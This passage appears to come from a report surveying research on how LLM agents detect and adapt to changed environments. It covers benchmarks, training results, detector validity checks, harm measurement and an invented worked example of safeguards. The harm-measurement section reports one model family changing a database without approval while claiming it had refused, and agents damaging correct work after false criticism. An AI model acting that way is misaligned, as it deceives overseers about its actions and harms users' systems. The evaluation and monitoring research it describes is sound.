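Chance can also affect an agent's results differently on the two systems in a pair. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a study of planning with incomplete information, uses the same list of random seeds for every method. Each seed fixes the hidden state and the noise. The language model's sampling still varies, so each pair needs several runs.

### How AGNI makes pairs

Singh and colleagues built a pipeline named AGNI that turns existing command-line tasks into pairs. GPT-5.5 does all the work that needs a language model:

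1. It attempts the original task eight times. AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. It lists the assumptions behind the successful attempts, for example that a certain directory is writable.
3. It proposes changes that would each break one assumption.
4. It builds the changed environment and writes a solution adapted to it. The instruction and the criterion for success stay the same.
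5. AGNI runs both solutions in the changed environment. The adapted one must pass and the original one must fail.
6. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times. At least one attempt must succeed, every success must involve adapting to the change, and no attempt may cheat the grader.

The researchers then measured each agent's success rate on the original tasks ($P_{\text{base}}$), on the changed tasks ($P_{\text{changed}}$), and on the changed tasks with a note that describes the change but not how to deal with it ($P_{\text{told}}$). From these they computed the adaptation gap and the share of it that the note recovers:

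$$\text{gap} = P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{changed}}, \qquad \text{recovery} = \frac{P_{\text{told}} - P_{\text{changed}}}{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{changed}}}$$

For example, an agent with success rates of 90%, 50% and 78% has a gap of 40 points and a recovery of 70%.

### Recognising a change and acting on it

On the main set of 140 pairs, the average success of seven models fell from 84.1% on the original tasks to 53.4% on the changed ones. It also fell on two other sets, from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%. Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict success on the changed ones. GPT-5.4-mini solved more of the original tasks in the main set than DeepSeek-V4-Flash (94.5% compared with 89.4%) but fewer of the changed ones (61.9% compared with 74.2%).

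These figures don't measure how much agents' performance would drop after a typical software update, because AGNI keeps only changes that break the original solution. The seven models also predate GPT-6, and newer models may adapt better.

The note about the change recovered an average of 71.7% of the gap, ranging from 59.2% to 82.1% across models. Most of the loss therefore came from agents not knowing what had changed, and the rest came from tasks they failed even with the note.

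To find out where agents without the note went wrong, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of the runs on changed tasks. An agent counted as recognising a change if it treated some evidence as unexpected, as diagnosing the change if it identified the changed condition, and as revising its strategy if a new method got past the obstacle.

| Main set | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
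| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Repeated a failed approach at least once | 9.8% | 40.7% |
| Solved the changed task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

The two models recognised changes about equally often, but Grok-4.20 failed much more often to identify the cause or overcome it. A safeguard that only flags an anomaly would probably help this model less than one that also identifies the cause.

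The comparison isn't quite fair. GPT-5.5 ran with high reasoning effort and Grok-4.20 ran without reasoning, which can matter a lot. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, solved 41.5% of the changed tasks at low effort and 61.9% at high effort. Grok-4.20 is also weaker on the original tasks, so some of its failed revisions may reflect a lack of skill with the tools. GPT-5.5 also labelled the runs of all the models, including its own.

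### Training on changed systems

Singh and colleagues also tested whether training helps, using two reinforcement-learning methods on the small model Qwen3-8B. GRPO rewards attempts that do better than other attempts at the same task, and ECHO also trains the model to predict the terminal's output. Each training set had 8,000 tasks. The mixed set contained 4,000 original tasks and a changed version of each.

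| Training | Original tasks solved | Changed tasks solved | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 |
| GRPO, original tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 |
| ECHO, original tasks only | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 |
| GRPO, original and changed tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 |
| The same, with the model naming each command's purpose | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 |

Training on original tasks alone improved success on both original and changed tasks but widened the gap between them. With GRPO, replacing half of the training tasks with changed ones raised success on changed tasks from 11.1% to 29.5%. Success was similar, at 27.6%, when the changed tasks were versions of tasks other than the originals in the training set.

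The gap can be misleading on its own, because an agent that fails everything has a gap of zero. The untrained model has a slightly smaller gap than the model trained with GRPO on both kinds of task, but it solves only a quarter as many changed tasks. Success on changed tasks divided by success on original tasks is a clearer measure. This ratio is 20% for both the untrained model and the model trained with GRPO on original tasks, 38% after ECHO, and 49% after GRPO on both kinds of task.

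AGNI made both the training changes and the test changes, so the model may have partly learned the patterns in AGNI's changes. On a harder set of tasks, which AGNI also changed, success rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

Rewarding behaviour that looks careful did little to improve success. In the last version in the table, the model labels each command as, for example, diagnosing a problem or verifying a result. An extra reward for recovering from failures and verifying results raised the share of runs that ended with a check from 49.4% to 87.3%, but success on changed tasks rose only from 37.9% to 38.0%. Another reward, for trying new fixes after a diagnosis, raised the share of failed commands from 17.0% to 41.2% and lowered success to 25.1%. An operator should therefore not judge a safeguard by how often the agent appears to diagnose or verify.

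### Hidden rules that change without notice

In AGNI's tests, the system differs from the start, whereas *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) changes the rules partway through. In one of its scenarios, the agent supervises a factory and chooses one of four responses to each work order, such as keeping the current sequence or moving the order to another line. The agent reads eight numbers about the order, and a hidden rule based on three of them determines how good each response is. It can learn the rule by submitting its own test cases, and it receives a score after each batch of eight real orders.

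The rule changes without notice after the fifth, sixth or seventh of 12 batches. A different number replaces one of the three relevant ones, and another of the three now has the opposite effect. The format of the orders stays the same.

The main measure is calibrated accuracy. If $\bar p$ is the agent's average score on a scale from the worst response (0) to the best (1), and $\bar b$ is the average score of random choices, then

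$$\text{calibrated accuracy} = \frac{\bar p - \bar b}{1 - \bar b}$$

An agent that averages 0.8 where random choices average 0.4 scores 67%. The best of eight models, Gemini-3.8-Flash, reached 67.3% over 256 episodes, and GPT-6 Sol reached 61.9%. For the six models that did clearly better than chance before the change, accuracy fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after it. In the last two batches, their accuracy was still 7 to 19 points below its earlier level.

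The researchers also had each agent report which numbers mattered and in which direction, once just before the change and once at the end. The two reports were identical in 36.3% of 2,037 eligible episodes, ranging from 12.1% for Gemini-3.8-Flash to 65.6% for GPT-6 Luna. In those episodes, the agent hadn't updated its account of the rule. An agent could also change its report without understanding the change. Llama-3.1-8B gave different reports in two-thirds of episodes but scored only 6.3% for identifying what had changed.

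Reversed effects were especially hard to detect. The agents correctly identified 10.8% of reversals, compared with 33.5% of the additions and removals of relevant numbers. In one episode, GPT-6 Sol submitted two test cases that differed only in whether the factory line was slowing down or speeding up. The results showed that the effect of the change in speed had reversed, but the agent still gave the old direction in its final report.

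Submitting more test cases didn't make agents more accurate. When Wang and colleagues required agents to submit test cases before every batch, accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 points, a change that could be due to chance. Letting agents still see the earlier orders and their results raised accuracy by 10.3 points.

### Changes that these tests leave out

Many of AGNI's changes cause visible failures. The instructions for building a changed task require the change to "be visible in the agent's token stream", for example in a file listing or an error message. In one task, the usual command for starting a server in the background returns `Operation not permitted`. An agent that continues as if this error had not appeared is ignoring plain evidence, as agents did in the earlier tool-fault experiments.

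Some of the changes produce no error message. In another task, the agent has to count errors and warnings in log files that now use a different text encoding, and the usual search returns zero for both. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini questioned the zeros, inspected the raw bytes and counted correctly. In another, GPT-5.5 also found the zeros suspicious, but it repeated the same kind of search and reported them as the answer.

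AGNI's filter can remove the changes that matter most for safety. If the grader for machines A and B checked only for free disk space, emptying `backup` would pass on both. AGNI would discard the pair because the original solution still passes on B, even though it destroys the live files there.

Neither test measures irreversible damage done before the agent detects the change. AGNI grades only the final state, so an agent can fail several times, repair its mistakes and pass. In *AdaExploreBench*, a bad choice lowers the score for one order, and the feedback helps the agent do better on the next batch. One of Yin and Du's tests comes closer to using identical text. The instructions and shop pages stay the same, but the colour that counts as "warm" changes from yellow to red. The agent still receives a reward that reveals the mistake, whereas `rm` prints nothing.

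The text in *AdaExploreBench* may also contain an accidental clue. *AdaExploreBench* selects the orders after the change so that the best response differs under the old and new rules in half of them. This selection can alter the mix of numbers, so a detector that reads only the orders might pick up that difference and appear to have found the new rule.

### Checking the pairs first

A stricter test needs proof that the pairs work as intended. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which a value, such as the location of a clinic appointment, changes after the agent has read it. An agent might seem to rely on an outdated location when the update actually came too early for it to have seen the old one. Before any agent runs, EnvOS therefore checks that the change happens once and at the right moment, that a scripted solution succeeds, and that the grader separates right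 from wrong results.

In their clinic test, Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in 0 of 16 tasks without further information, 2 of 16 with a reminder to check the original page, and 15 of 16 when the confirmation page showed the current location. Grading can go wrong even with careful checks. When other people deliberately corrupted 39 run records, Kadu and colleagues' pipeline caught 25.

The agent's histories on the two systems in a pair must also be impossible to tell apart up to the risky action. An operator can check this by running the agent's recorded commands on both systems and comparing the output. The first output that differs is the first evidence of which system the agent is using. Any difference before the intended one, such as a different hostname, is a flaw in the test.

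Timestamps and process numbers differ from run to run anyway, so the operator also needs a classifier trained to distinguish changed from unchanged systems using the text before the first revealing result. On pairs that it didn't see in training, its AUROC should be close to 0.5. With $n$ independent histories of each kind and no real difference, chance alone gives the AUROC a standard error of about

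$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{6n}}$$

The AUROC will usually fall between 0.44 and 0.56 with 200 histories of each kind, and between about 0.47 and 0.53 with 1,000. This check can miss a rare clue. A version banner on 3% of changed systems would raise the AUROC to only 0.515, so comparing the outputs directly is still necessary.

### Unchanged controls and separate scores

Systems whose behaviour has not changed can be used to measure how often a detector raises false alarms. Some should look exactly like the changed systems, and others should look different. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026), which tests whether monitors can detect when an agent's stored skills are out of date, includes both kinds. In *EnvOS*, one control moves a clinic appointment unrelated to the task.

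A change in appearance can also make a task harder. In half of the text games in *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the characters, objects or layout change between episodes but the core rules stay the same. Agents can learn more slowly in these games, so slower learning alone doesn't show that the rules have changed.

The operator should score each detector separately before and after the first result that reveals the changed behaviour. Before that result, no detector should do better than chance. If one does much better, the test probably contains an accidental clue. After it, the detection rate measures how well the detector uses evidence. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) follows a similar principle by not penalising agents for facts that their actions couldn't have revealed.

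Tests need to report both detection delay and false alarms, because reducing one can increase the other. In *RoboThink* (2026), a language model estimates how far a robot's movements drift off course. When the drift reversed, the model reported it one call late. With a warning in the prompt that the drift might change, it reported the reversal at the first call. When there was no drift, the success rate was 89% with the warning and 91% without it, a difference of about one episode in 45.

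### Measuring harm

Evaluators have to measure harm by checking the state of the system, because the agent's account can be wrong. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) used a program to compare a company database before and after each run. One family of models made a change that needed approval but said it had refused. A grader that read only the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal.

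The transcript can still contain evidence that the final state lacks. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, used one language model to judge the transcript and another to inspect the system. In two test environments, the judges together found 94% of confirmed harms, while the transcript judge alone found 53%. A single judge with access to both sources missed more harms than the judge that inspected only the system.

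A single run without damage is weak evidence that an agent is safe. Khurdi found no task on which a model caused damage every time. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task, or 16%. At that rate, a single run would miss the problem 84% of the time, and an operator would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once.

The results should also include any harm that agents cause on unchanged systems, because a false alarm can lead to damage. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents that had finished a task correctly and then received a message saying that the work was wrong. Some damaged the work while trying to fix it.

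### A worked example with invented results

The numbers in this table are invented. An operator tests four safeguards on 200 changed machines like B and 200 unchanged machines like A. An alarm stops the agent at once, and without one the agent empties `backup`. If the agent runs `stat` before deleting, the output is the first result that reveals the change. Otherwise, the first such result is the listing of `data` after the deletion. On unchanged machines, the operator uses the same command's output as the dividing line.

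| Safeguard | Alarms before the revealing result, changed / unchanged | Alarms after it, changed / unchanged | Median delay in actions | Changed machines that lost live files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity threshold | 11 / 9 | 8 / 10 | 4 | 189 |
| Surprise detector | 4 / 5 | 180 / 4 | 1 | 196 |
| Classifier trained on earlier tests | 150 / 10 | 30 / 5 | 1 | 50 |
| `stat` before deletion | 0 / 0 | 194 / 2 | 0 | 6 |

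The perplexity threshold does no better than chance at either stage. Nearly all of the surprise detector's alarms come after the deletion, and 196 machines lose their files. The detector still looks excellent if the operator reports only totals, since it flags 92% of changed machines and 4.5% of unchanged ones.

The trained classifier seems to save 150 machines, but it does so before any result reveals which machines have changed. Something like a hostname probably identified them, so the operator has to fix the test before drawing conclusions about the classifier.

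The `stat` check prevents most of the harm because it reveals the difference before the agent deletes anything. The six losses could come from runs in which the agent skipped the check or ignored its output, and the operator would have to read those runs to find out.

The test has equal numbers of changed and unchanged machines, which is unusual in real systems. If 100 of 10,000 machines have a link, the `stat` check would correctly stop the agent on about 97 of them and wrongly stop it on about 99 of the others. The figure of 99 is rough, because two false alarms among 200 unchanged machines are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6%, or about 12 to 350 false alarms. An operator who wants to know how often a safeguard will interrupt normal work therefore needs to test far more unchanged machines than changed ones.
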